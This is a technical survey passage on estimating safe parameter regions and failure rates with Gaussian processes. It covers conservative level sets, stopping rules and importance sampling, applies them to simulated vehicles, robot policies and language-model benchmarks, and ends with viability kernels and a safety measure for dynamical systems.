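Even if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, an engineer who approves every setting with at least a 0.95 probability of being safe may approve one that fails. For 20 independent settings at exactly 0.95, the chance that all are safe is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Neighbouring settings are correlated, so the real chance is usually higher, but it can still be well below 0.95.

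The cautious kind of set estimate mentioned earlier, known as a conservative estimate, controls the probability for the whole set. Azzimonti and colleagues define it as the largest set of the form

C = {x : p(x) ≥ ρ}  with  P(every point of C is safe) ≥ α

Here p(x) is the safe probability, α is the required confidence and ρ is a cut-off. Raising ρ shrinks the set and makes it more likely to be entirely safe, so the algorithm finds ρ by bisection. At each step it computes the joint probability that f is on the safe side of the threshold at many points of the set, taking their correlations into account.

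A function of one parameter with ten trials illustrates this. The two middle columns give the expected error as a share of the range.

| Set | Cut-off ρ | Failing settings included | Safe settings left out | Probability that the whole set is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe more likely than not | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.07 |
| 95% at each setting | 0.95 | 0.0006 | 0.168 | 0.87 |
| Conservative, 95% overall | 0.987 | 0.0001 | 0.187 | 0.95 |

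Approving each setting separately, with a cut-off of 0.95 on its probability of being safe, gives only an 87% chance that all the approved settings are safe. Raising that chance to 95% requires a cut-off of 0.987, which excludes slightly more of the safe settings. Most of the excluded safe settings are already lost when the cut-off rises from 0.50 to 0.95.

Azzimonti and colleagues applied the method to simulations of a nuclear storage facility with two parameters, the density of the plutonium oxide and the thickness of the water. A setting counts as safe if its neutron multiplication factor is at most 0.92, which leaves a margin below the critical value of 1. They started with 15 simulations and added 60 more in batches of three, choosing each batch to reduce the expected volume of safe settings left out of the estimate. At the end, the median volume left out was 27% lower than when they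 chose simulations to reduce the variance everywhere.

A conservative set can be almost empty in higher dimensions. On random functions of five parameters, the estimates covered only a small part of the true safe set after 6 initial trials and 120 more, and the expected volume they left out was still about a thousand times their own volume. With ten trials on a five-parameter robot, a conservative set would probably contain little more than the area immediately around the successful trials.

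Azzimonti and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also depends on the model being correct. If the true standard deviation were 1.53 times the predicted one, as in the rescaling example, a setting at the 0.987 cut-off would have only a 0.93 probability of being safe. They recommend comparing the sets for several confidence levels, such as 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995.

### Deciding when to stop

If readings are noisy, a rule to stop once the model has confidently classified every setting may never be met, because settings very close to the threshold can take an enormous number of trials to classify. The LSE algorithm avoids this problem by allowing a tolerance around the threshold. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar margin to turn the model's probabilities into a stopping rule.

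They consider a finite list of candidate settings, each of which can be above the threshold, below it, or too close to call, meaning within ε/2 of it on either side. The algorithm assigns each setting to whichever of the three descriptions has the highest probability. Let r(x) be the probability that this assignment is wrong:

r(x) = 1 − max{P(f(x) > t), P(f(x) ≤ t), P(f(x) within ε/2 of t)}

The next trial takes place where r(x) is largest, and the search stops when

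1 − Σ r(x) ≥ δ

In this rule, δ is the required confidence, typically 0.99. The probability that at least one assignment is wrong is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is wrong, so when the search stops, all the assignments are correct with probability at least δ.

The two-trial example shows why the third description matters. After a further trial at x = 1 gave +0.2, the misclassification probability at the new estimated boundary, x = 1.14, was still 0.5, although the standard deviation there was only 0.05. With ε = 0.4, the value at x = 1.14 is almost certainly within 0.2 of the threshold, and r is below 0.001. At x = 3, r is 0.13, which alone exceeds the total of 0.01 that the rule allows, so the search continues on the untested side.

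Choosing ε directly is difficult, because a sensible value depends on the noise and the range of f. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore let the user choose L, the minimum number of readings a setting should receive before the algorithm can give up on classifying it, and calculate ε from that:

ε = 2 z √(σ_n² σ_f² / (σ_n² + L σ_f²)),  with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − δ)/(2m))

The square root is the standard deviation that would remain after L readings at one setting, and m is the number of candidates. With the paper's values of L = 5, δ = 0.99 and m = 400, z is about 4.2. If the noise is small compared with the variation in f, settings within about 1.9 noise standard deviations of the threshold are too close to classify, and an engineer should leave them out of the safe set. For noise-free readings the formula gives ε = 0, so the engineer has to choose the margin directly.

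Ishibashi and colleagues tested the stopping rule on three noisy functions of two parameters and on measurements from two silicon ingots for solar cells, where the task was to find regions with too many impurities. One competing rule stopped only when every setting was classified, and it often used up the whole budget first. Another sampled possible functions from the model and stopped when 95% of them gave an F1 score above 0.95. It sometimes stopped while the estimate was still improving, and the actual F1 score tended to be below 0.95. The new rule stopped once the score had levelled off, using the same parameter values on every problem. Ishibashi and colleagues describe it as conservative, so it may use more trials than necessary. The choice of acquisition function made little difference in these tests, so a good stopping rule was the main way to save trials.

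The guarantee in this rule is a probability computed from the Gaussian process, so it is only as reliable as the model. Suppose the search stops when the values of r add up to 0.01, but the true standard deviations are 1.53 times the predicted ones. If one setting accounts for the whole 0.01, the true probability that it is assigned to the wrong side of the threshold is 0.06. If 400 settings contribute equally, each has an r of 0.000025, so its mean is about 4 predicted standard deviations from the threshold. That is 2.7 true standard deviations, and the expected number of wrong assignments is 1.6. Checking the coverage of 95% intervals on 20 held-out trials would reveal almost nothing about errors this far into the tails.

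An overconfident model also stops the search before collecting the data that could reveal its error. The model can then fail to learn a failure region properly, as happened in many of Yeh's runs.

After stopping, the engineer can check the estimated safe set without relying on the model by testing settings picked at random from it. If the system is deterministic and ten such trials all pass, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 26% of the set fails. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 trials without a failure.

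## Failure rates and tests of vehicles, robots and generative models

When a simulated car crashes or a language model gets a test question wrong, the tester loses only the time and computation spent on the trial. The tester can therefore run as many failing trials as are useful, and often wants to know how frequently the system will fail in use.

### From a boundary to a failure rate

Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (*Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, 2019) mapped when a simulated car with a radar sensor hits the last vehicle of a traffic jam in a bend. They varied the car's speed (40 to 70 km/h), the other vehicle's speed (5 to 20 km/h) and the radar's opening angle (10 to 25 degrees). They fitted a Gaussian process classifier to the collision labels to estimate the boundary between runs with and without a collision. One point on this boundary,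 at 47.25 km/h, 15.5 km/h and 12.25 degrees, lies between a simulated collision and a very similar run without one.

Batsch and colleagues fixed all their trials in advance and left adaptive selection to future work. They compared random trials with a Latin hypercube, a design that spreads trials evenly along each parameter. With 90 training trials each, the two designs gave boundaries up to 4.5 units apart, on a scale that mixes km/h and degrees. With 900 trials each, the gap shrank to 1.25. Of the two classifiers trained on 90 trials, one made no errors on ten test scenarios and the other made one. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that gets a quarter of all scenarios wrong still has a 24% chance of making at most one error in ten.

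This map doesn't give a collision rate, because the ranges of speeds and angles say nothing about how common each combination is on the road. That information comes from an operating distribution w(x), which describes how often each condition occurs in use:

failure rate = ∫ 1[x fails] w(x) dx

The indicator 1[x fails] is 1 for a failing condition and 0 otherwise. Monte Carlo sampling estimates the integral directly by drawing M conditions from w, running the system on each and taking the fraction that fail. If the true rate is R, the standard error is √(R(1 − R)/M). For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, reducing the standard error to 10% of the rate takes almost a million runs. A Gaussian process fitted to a few hundred real runs can classify a million conditions with little computation, but its mistakes carry over into the estimated rate.

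Those mistakes matter most when failures are rare. In the two-trial example, with +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2, the estimated boundary is at x = 1. If the conditions in use are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4, the estimated failure rate is the probability that x is above 1, which is 0.62%. A third trial, with a result of +0.2 at x = 1, moves the boundary to 1.14 and cuts the estimated rate to 0.22%. If all settings from 0 to 3 were equally common, the same move would cut the rate only from 67% to 62%.

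The tester can also average the model's failure probabilities, 1 − p(x), instead of classifying each condition as safe or failing. After the first two trials, this gives a failure rate of 3.4%, compared with 0.62% from classification. The average is higher because it includes the chance that conditions on the safe side of the estimated boundary will fail. A large gap between the two figures suggests that more trials could change the estimate considerably.

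### Bayesian Safety Validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only pass or fail results. The method looks for failures, identifies the failure most likely to occur in use, and estimates the failure rate.

The method replaces each failure with a fixed positive number and each pass with a fixed negative one, then fits an ordinary Gaussian process regression to these numbers. A logistic function turns the prediction into a failure score F(x) between 0 and 1. This is fast and avoids the approximate inference that a Gaussian process classifier normally needs, but it has the drawbacks of regression on invented values. Moss and colleagues also fix the length scale and variance instead of fitting them.

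Each round runs three trials, one from each of three acquisition functions:

```
exploration:        maximize  σ(x) × w(x)^(1/(at))
boundary:           maximize  [F(x)(1 − F(x)) + 0.1 σ(x)] × w(x)^(1/(at))
failure sampling:   draw x with density proportional to [F(x) + 0.1 σ(x)] × w(x),
                    restricted to conditions where F(x) + 0.1 σ(x) ≥ 0.5
```

Here t is the round number and a is a constant. The product F(1 − F) is largest on the estimated boundary, where F is one half. The exponent on w gives common conditions more weight in early rounds and makes the weights more equal in later ones. If one condition is 100 times as common as another and a = 1, it gets 100 times the weight in round 1 but only 1.6 times in round 10. Failure sampling imitates the distribution of failures in use. If the model predicts no failures, this step ignores w and draws in proportion to F + 0.1σ.

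For a deterministic system, the final estimate uses a grid of conditions, 500 × 500 for two parameters:

failure rate ≈ Σ w(xᵢ) 1[F(xᵢ) ≥ 0.5] / Σ w(xᵢ)

Moss and colleagues treat this as a form of importance sampling, which means drawing conditions from one distribution and reweighting them to represent another. The weights correct for the even spacing of the grid but not for errors in the boundary, because every classification in the sum comes from the model. If the system is random, the method instead uses the actual results of the trials. Each result gets the weight w(x)/v(x), where v(x) is the density from which the search drew that trial, and the estimate is the weighted share of failures.

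In one test, a model trained on 999 uniformly random trials classified 99.2% of the range correctly, but its estimate of the failure rate was off by 26%. With trials chosen by the three acquisition functions, the model classified 99.98% correctly and its estimate was off by 0.7%.

They also tested the acquisition functions separately, on a problem with two square failure regions, one of which was less likely to come up in use than the other. They gave each version 90 trials and averaged the figures over five runs.

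| Acquisition functions | Trials that failed | Range classified correctly | Error in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 98.0% | 4% |
| Boundary | 41% | 96.0% | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 96.0% | 22% |
| Exploration and boundary | 19% | 98.0% | 18% |
| Boundary and failure sampling | 44% | 96.5% | 25% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 97.6% | 10% |
| All three | 30% | 97.8% | 4% |

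Boundary refinement alone classified 96% of the range correctly but got the failure rate almost completely wrong. Moss and colleagues explain that without exploration, refinement tends to exploit a single failure region. Exploration alone estimated the rate nearly as well as all three together (4.4% against 3.6%), and five runs are too few to establish that difference. The combination had a clearer advantage in finding about seven times as many failures, which helps engineers who want to fix the system.

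The main experiment tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. A flight simulator generated the images from two parameters, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. The operating distribution put most approaches near a slope of 3 degrees and gave more weight to short distances. A trial failed if the network did not find the runway.

Of the method's 999 trials, 571 failed, and it estimated a failure rate of 0.58%. The estimate settled after just over 400 trials. Random sampling from the operating distribution would have produced about six failures in 999 trials, and the resulting estimate would have had a standard error of about 40% of the rate. The detector's true failure rate is unknown, so the experiment can't show that 0.58% is accurate. The figure also depends on the assumed operating distribution, which Moss and colleagues suggest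 learning from flight data. They propose repeating some of the safe test points in real flights to check the simulator.

### When to stop refining the boundary

Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, noticed that boundary refinement can stop improving the failure rate long before the budget runs out. On a function with two parameters and four failure regions, the estimate was as good after 100 trials as after 150. Their solution is to spend the remaining trials differently. It requires graded readings without noise, and works as follows:

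1. Draw a large sample of M conditions from the operating distribution and keep it fixed.
2. Refine the boundary with trials anywhere in the range. After every ten trials, use the model to recompute the failure rate R in the sample.
3. Stop refining when R has changed by less than √(R(1 − R)/M) twice in a row and at least ten trials have failed.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on the sampled conditions with the highest entropy. Refit the model and use the true results for these conditions in the final estimate.

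The limit in step 3 is the standard error that the estimate would have even with a perfect model, so smaller changes aren't worth pursuing. The sample has to stay the same because a new one would add random changes. R can still settle at a value that is too low if the search has missed a whole failure region.

Choosing trials by entropy tends to place them close to a boundary that is already well located. This is useful in step 4, where each trial determines whether one uncertain condition in the sample counts as a failure. When failures are rare, only a few sampled conditions fail, so a few hundred true results can noticeably improve the estimate.

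Booth and Renganathan compared methods on four test functions with two to six parameters, true failure rates between 0.001% and 0.043%, and budgets of 150 to 600 trials. Over 30 repetitions, the two-stage design was more accurate on three functions than refining the boundary throughout, and about equally accurate on the simplest. Importance sampling, which drew the remaining trials from a distribution fitted to the predicted failures, gave estimates that were right on average but varied widely between repetitions.

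They also tried training the model only on conditions from the operating distribution, which was simpler but gave poor results. Almost all of these conditions were common and safe, so the model learned too little about the rare ones that failed.

The practical test was a simulation of air flowing around a wing, with seven inputs and nearly 30 minutes of computing per run. A wing failed if its ratio of lift to drag was below 3. The model was a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several Gaussian processes to represent functions that change smoothly in some places and abruptly in others. The test was done twice, with a budget of 500 runs each time. Boundary refinement stopped after 180 runs in the first repetition and 160 in the second, and step 4 used the remaining 320 and 340 runs to check sampled conditions. The final estimates of the failure rate were 0.0337% and 0.0343%, or about 850 of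 the 2.5 million sampled conditions. The close agreement suggests that the initial trials had little influence on the estimates, but both could share an error from the model.

### Guiding importance sampling with the model

The best v(x) for importance sampling is the distribution of failures in use, which is w(x) restricted to failing conditions and divided by the failure rate. Every trial drawn from it would fail and have a weight w(x)/v(x) equal to the failure rate, so a single trial would give the exact failure rate. But constructing this distribution requires knowing which conditions fail and how often they occur.

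One reason importance sampling did badly in the 2025 comparison was that the final estimate ignored all the trials used to train the model. The same two researchers address this in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026), where every trial improves both the model and the estimate. Their method draws new trials from a mixture:

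v(x) = (1 − η) × smoothed version of [w(x) h(x)^0.97] + η w(x)

Here h(x) = 1 − p(x) is the model's failure probability. The exponent of 0.97 slightly reduces how much the method relies on the model. The share of trials drawn directly from the operating distribution is η, which shrinks slowly as the search goes on. Renganathan and Booth prove that, under certain conditions, v approaches the ideal distribution as trials accumulate and the search won't permanently miss a failure region.

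With few trials, that guarantee provides little assurance. If a failure region accounts for 0.01% of use, 100 trials from the operating distribution have only a 1% chance of hitting it. The search has a better chance if the model's uncertainty about the region is high, because h(x) is then well above zero there and the first part of the mixture also samples the region.

The final estimate adds a correction to the model's own failure rate:

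failure rate ≈ rate predicted by the model + weighted average of (true result − predicted result)

The first term uses a very large number of model predictions, which take little compute. The second term uses the real trials and is meant to correct the model's bias. But a Gaussian process fitted to noise-free readings reproduces the readings it was trained on, so the difference between the true and predicted results is zero for those trials. In the algorithm as written, only the latest batch (five trials in the experiments) can contribute to the correction, so the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on the model.

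The method was still accurate in the tests. For a loaded beam with four inputs and a failure rate of 0.035%, the estimate was close after about 75 trials. For a shaft under bending and torsion, with five inputs and a rate of 0.00047%, it was close after fewer than 100 trials. An earlier method that also combines a Gaussian process with importance sampling tended to overestimate the rate on a test function with several separate failure regions. The comparison included methods that Renganathan and Booth call "two-stage", which train a model and then run importance sampling separately. These differ from the 2025 two-stage design, so the paper doesn't show which of the researchers' two methods is better.

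### Testing a robot policy

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested one on a real robot arm. The three tasks were to pick up a block, set a cup upright, and take the lid off a pot and put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid and used three table heights and three camera positions.

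They ran all 2,331 configurations that the arm could handle, which took nearly 39 hours at about a minute per trial. They graded each trial in half-point steps, up to 2, 3 or 6 points depending on the task. Because they had every result, they could replay the testing offline and compare ways of choosing 100 trials against the full results. The adaptive methods started from 30 random trials.

Liao and colleagues measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is how far the predicted scores are from the true ones, and by log-likelihood, which also takes the predicted uncertainty into account. Adaptive testing typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the lowest error that random testing reached in 100 trials. It needed 50 to 65 fewer to match random testing's best log-likelihood. Its results also varied less from run to run, which matters to someone who can do only one.

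The best overall combination in this study was a deep ensemble, here four neural networks trained from different random starting points, with an information score called BALD used to choose the trials. BALD subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual networks from the uncertainty of the ensemble, so it is high where each network is confident but the networks disagree. With the same score, the Gaussian process was competitive on error but not on log-likelihood.

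For a Gaussian process with fixed kernel settings and constant noise, BALD always picks the test setting with the largest variance, so it can't improve on the variance score. It can choose differently if the kernel settings are also uncertain. One of the models Liao and colleagues list averages over the kernel settings.

Part of the ensemble's advantage over random testing may come from the model rather than the choice of trials, because the random-testing baseline always used a Gaussian process. The study also didn't compare its methods with evenly spread trials, the baseline that Letham and colleagues recommend. None of the scores was designed to find a threshold, so the results concern the accuracy of the whole performance map, not of a failure boundary.

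Liao and colleagues then used the map to decide where to collect more training demonstrations. They compared configurations where the model confidently predicted low scores, including ones the robot had never tried, with configurations where the robot had failed during testing. On the cup task, demonstrations at the predicted failures raised the average score by 0.45 points, and those at the observed failures raised it by 0.61. Observed failures also worked better on the pot task. The predicted failures had lower scores before the added training, so knowing where a policy did worst was not enough to identify the most helpful demonstrations.

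### Estimating error rates of generative models

A language model's inputs are texts, which have no obvious length scale. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) learns the correlations between questions from other models' results. If earlier models tended to fail the same two questions, a new model's failure on one raises its predicted chance of failing the other. Suppose each question has a prior failure probability of 0.3 and a variance of 0.2, and their covariance is 0.15. Without noise, a failure on the first question raises the prediction for the second to 0.3 + (0.15/0.2) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.825.

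The target is the average score over a benchmark, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. This is a failure rate in which every question has equal weight. Huang and colleagues use Bayesian quadrature, which computes the mean and variance of this average from the Gaussian process. With M questions, they are

estimated rate = (1/M) Σᵢ μ(xᵢ)

variance of the rate = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where c is the covariance given the answers so far. The next question is the one that would reduce the variance of the rate most. This choice doesn't depend on the answers, so a tester could select a whole batch in advance.

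They tested the method with 16 models and nine benchmarks. The table gives the error, in percentage points, in the estimated failure rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash after testing 1% of the questions in each of six benchmarks. The methods in the two right-hand columns use correlations learned from other models' results.

| Benchmark | Random questions, simple average | Random questions, learned correlations | Chosen questions, learned correlations |
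|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| ToxicChat (safety) | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| DICES (safety) | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

On every benchmark except MMLU, including the three not in the table, most of the improvement came from the other models' results rather than the choice of questions. In a comparison on four benchmarks, competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions as ProEval to get within one percentage point of the true rate. ProEval often needed only one or two. An estimate that accurate after one question must come almost entirely from earlier models' results.

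This dependence arises because a covariance matrix computed from N earlier models has rank at most N − 1. With 15 earlier models, the Gaussian process therefore treats the new model's results on all the questions as depending on at most 14 unknown numbers. A few answers can determine these numbers well, but the Gaussian process cannot represent a pattern of failures that none of the earlier models showed. Huang and colleagues found that the wrong choice of earlier models could increase the error by up to 100 times. They therefore group models by their results on other benchmarks, use only those in the same group as the new model, and give no estimate if the group has fewer than three members.

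A new benchmark has no earlier results, so the correlations have to come from similarities between the questions' texts. In this setting, one version of the method still beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks but did worse on DICES, StrategyQA and SVAMP.

All these estimates apply regression to pass/fail results, which keeps the calculations exact. Huang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process classifier with Laplace's approximation, and it often did worse. Its error was 16.5 percentage points on StrategyQA and 5.2 on SVAMP. They say more work is needed before drawing conclusions about classifiers. Laplace's approximation pulls probabilities towards one half, so a better approximation might give a different result.

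The same Gaussian process can guide a search for failures. The search is limited to questions whose predicted score plus an uncertainty margin exceeds a threshold, and it picks the most uncertain of them. A language model then uses such questions as examples to write new, harder ones, on topics that a separate rule selects for variety. Huang and colleagues report failure rates about two to five times as high as those of other methods that generate questions with a language model. The generated questions can reveal weaknesses, but a tester shouldn't include them in a failure rate without knowing how often similar questions occur in use.

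### When a Gaussian process is worth the trouble

With enough trials, a tester can do without a model. *ROBOGATE* (2026) relies on thousands of simulated trials and simple binning, which divides the parameter range into cells and counts the failures in each. Three parameters with five intervals each give 125 cells. If 5,000 trials are spread evenly, each cell gets 40, and the standard error of its failure rate is at most 8 percentage points. Binning requires no kernel, and an abrupt change in the results distorts only the cells it passes through.

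Binning works poorly with few trials or many parameters. With 100 trials, at least 25 of the 125 cells are empty, and eight parameters would produce 390,625 cells. A Gaussian process can still make predictions in these cases by sharing information between neighbouring settings, although their accuracy depends on the kernel. A standard fit is slow with many trials because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of trials.

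Whether to estimate a failure rate by plain random sampling depends on how rare failures are and how long a trial takes. At the runway detector's estimated failure rate of 0.58%, random sampling needs about 17,000 trials for a standard error of 10% of the rate. At one second per trial, this would take less than five hours, and the result would not depend on a model of the boundary. At a rate of one in 100,000, the same precision would take ten million trials, or 116 days. The wing simulation takes half an hour per run and has a failure rate of about 0.034%, so random sampling would take roughly 17 years on one machine, compared with about ten days for the 500 runs of the two-stage design.

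## A safety measure for systems that fail some time after the mistake

The methods so far treat each trial as a separate run whose result depends only on the chosen setting. They don't suit a system whose state keeps changing, such as a running robot. An action that is safe in one state can cause a failure in another, and the failure may come several steps later.

### States that are doomed but have not failed

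Heim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a spaceship hovering over a planet whose gravity gets stronger near the ground. A small version has five states, from 1 (the highest) to 5 (a crash). At each step the ship can use no thrust (action 0), some thrust (action 1) or full thrust (action 2). The table gives the next state for each state and action.

| State | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
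|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 (crash) | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 (crash) | 5 (crash) | 5 (crash) |

Suppose the ship starts in state 1 and takes actions 0, 0 and 1. It is now in state 4 and hasn't crashed, but it will crash at the next step whatever it does. The mistake was taking action 1 in state 3. If each step is labelled by whether the ship crashes during it, only the final step counts as a failure, and by then the crash was unavoidable. If every step of a run that crashes counts as a failure, the first two steps do too, although they were harmless.

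The delay can be longer in the continuous version that Heim and colleagues simulate, where s is the distance the ship has sunk and the ground is at s = 2. The ship sinks at a speed of 0.1 + tanh(0.75s) − a, where a is the thrust. The controller can change the thrust once per second, up to a maximum of 0.5. Full thrust balances gravity at s = 0.565. A ship that has sunk further than this will keep sinking even at full thrust, so it can't avoid hitting the ground from 72% of the range from 0 to 2. From s = 1, a ship at full thrust takes about 2.6 seconds to hit the ground, so its next two steps would both count as successes.

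Running robots can have doomed states too. *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) studies the spring-legged runner with its landing angle limited to between 0 and 30 degrees. The runner's state is the share of its energy that is potential energy at the top of each hop. Once this share is below 0.675, every allowed landing angle leads to a fall, either immediately or after lower and lower hops.

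### The viability kernel and the viable set

The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. The viable set contains the state-action pairs that lead into the viability kernel. In the five-state example, the kernel is states 1, 2 and 3. The viable set contains all three actions in states 1 and 2, but only action 2 in state 3. State 3 is viable even though the ship can never climb out of it, because full thrust keeps it there indefinitely.

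If the dynamics are known, a computer can find both sets by trimming. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) started with every state-action pair that doesn't fail immediately, removed the pairs that lead to a state with no remaining actions, and repeated this until nothing changed. For the spaceship, the only pair to remove is action 1 in state 3. For the runner, they first simulated one step for each pair in an 800 × 800 grid, or 640,000 steps. With the landing angle unrestricted, trimming removed few or no pairs except in unusual cases, so the runner's doomed states probably come mostly from the limit on its angle.

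A grid becomes impractical with many dimensions. A viability kernel computed on a finite grid may also include unsafe states, as *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out.

These definitions assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. For systems with randomness, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a state as unviable if failure within a fixed time horizon is unavoidable with high probability.

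### Counting the actions that are left

Heim and colleagues define the safety measure Λ(s) as the quantity of viable actions in state s. This is a number of actions if there are finitely many, and a length, area or volume if actions are continuous. Each state-action pair gets the measure of the state it leads to:

Λ_Q(s, a) = Λ(s′), where s′ is the next state

Failed states have a measure of 0. For the spaceship, the values are:

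| State | Λ | Λ_Q, action 0 | Λ_Q, action 1 | Λ_Q, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pairs with Λ_Q above zero are exactly the viable set, except that with continuous actions, a pair on the edge of the set can be viable and still have a measure of zero. The size of Λ_Q gives more information than a viable-or-not label. For example, taking action 0 in state 2 is viable, but its value of 1 means the ship will then have only one way to survive.

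In the continuous version, Λ(s) is the length of the range of thrusts that keep the ship within s = 0.565 after one second. It is 0.5 at s = 0.1, where any thrust works, 0.36 at s = 0.3, and 0.09 at s = 0.5. A straight line through the last two values reaches zero very close to s = 0.565, so an engineer who knew them could estimate where the doomed region begins without crashing the ship. Pass or fail labels would not allow this estimate, because all three points would be passes.

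The measure can also distinguish designs with the same viability kernel. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz compared the spring-legged runner with one whose leg has a joint and a nonlinear stiffness. The two had the same viable states, but the jointed leg had a much larger viable set, which leaves more room for error in the landing angle.

A safe level set contains the states where Λ exceeds a chosen level λ, or the state-action pairs where Λ_Q exceeds it. With λ = 0, the set of pairs is the viable set. With λ = 2, the spaceship has to stay in states 1 and 2, so taking action 0 in state 2 is no longer allowed. A higher level can be useful when an engineer expects disturbances.

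Heim and colleagues say that a system can maintain any such level indefinitely, but their definitions guarantee this only for λ = 0. Suppose all three actions in state X lead to state Y, where one action keeps the system in Y and the other two cause a crash. Then Λ(X) = 3 and Λ(Y) = 1, so X is in the level set for λ = 2, but every action from X takes the system out of the set. To find the states where the level can be maintained, an engineer could treat all states with Λ at or below λ as failures and trim again.

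The measure counts the viable actions in a state but ignores what most of them lead to. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of measurement myopic. States 1 and 2 of the spaceship both have Λ = 3. If the ship chose its actions at random, its chance of being doomed or crashed after two steps would be 22% from state 2 and zero from state 1. Massiani and colleagues instead rate a controller by how varied its own actions can remain in the long run.

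A more common way to discourage failure is to subtract a penalty from the reward when it happens. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that any penalty above some finite size makes the best controller avoid failure whenever it can. But learning methods usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a penalty that arrives 20 steps after the mistake counts for only 12% of its size when the controller makes the choice. By contrast, a fatal action has Λ_Q = 0 however long the crash takes.

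### Learning the measure from single steps

Without a model of the dynamics, the learner sees only the next state and whether the system failed. It can still estimate Λ_Q with a simple rule. Write Λ̂ for the current estimate of Λ:

```
value recorded for (s, a)  =  0        if the step ended in failure
                              Λ̂(s′)    otherwise

Λ̂(s)  =  number of actions in s whose recorded value is above 0
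```

Except when the system fails, the learner uses one of its own estimates as data. Many methods in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, do the same.

Suppose all the spaceship's values start at 3. In each round, the learner tries every state-action pair once and uses the estimates from the end of the previous round.

| Pairs | Next state | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
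|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 4, any action | 5 (crash) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State 3, action 0 | 5 (crash) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State 3, action 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| State 3, action 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| State 2, action 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All others | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Round 1 records zeros only for the steps that crash. State 4 then has no action left with a value above zero, so its estimate drops to 0. Round 2 passes this zero back to the fatal mistake, action 1 in state 3. The estimate for state 3 is now 1, and round 3 passes this back to the pairs that lead there. All the values are then correct, and further rounds change nothing.

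The zeros spread only one step further back each time the learner revisits a pair. If it picks one of the 12 pairs at random for each trial, it needs about 36 trials on average to set all five unviable pairs to zero, and about 12 of those trials end in a crash.

### When the estimates are certain to converge

Theorem 1 of Heim and colleagues states that, with unlimited random sampling of all state-action pairs, the estimates for all unviable pairs converge to 0. Their proof covers deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions, and works as follows:

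1. A system in a doomed state can never return to a state it has already visited. If it could, it could repeat the loop for ever, and the state would be viable.
2. Every path from a doomed state therefore reaches failure within at most n steps, where n is the number of doomed states.
3. In a doomed state where the longest path has one step, every action fails immediately. Once the learner has tried them all, the state's estimate is 0 and stays there.
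4. In a state where the longest path has two steps, every action leads to failure or to one of the states in step 3. Trying all of them again brings this state's estimate to 0 as well, and the same argument covers longer paths.
5. The remaining unviable pairs lead from a viable state to a doomed one. They get a value of 0 the next time the learner tries them.

The sampling condition is unrealistic on a physical system because it requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, including those that make eventual failure unavoidable.

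The theorem also does not guarantee that the viable pairs get the right values. If all the estimates start at 0, for example, the learner records 0 after every step, and the estimates never change. The same could happen in state 3 alone. Full thrust there leads back to state 3, so if all three of its values are 0, the learner records another 0 when it tries full thrust. It would then treat state 3 as not viable, even though the ship can hover there forever.

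An optimistic start avoids this. If every viable pair starts with a value above zero, the estimate for each viable state starts at or above its true measure. It stays there because trying a viable pair leads to another viable state, so the pair's value stays above zero. Once the unviable pairs have reached zero, the estimates can't be too high either, so they are correct. The disadvantage is that an optimistic learner treats fatal actions as safe until it has tried them, which makes failures more likely.

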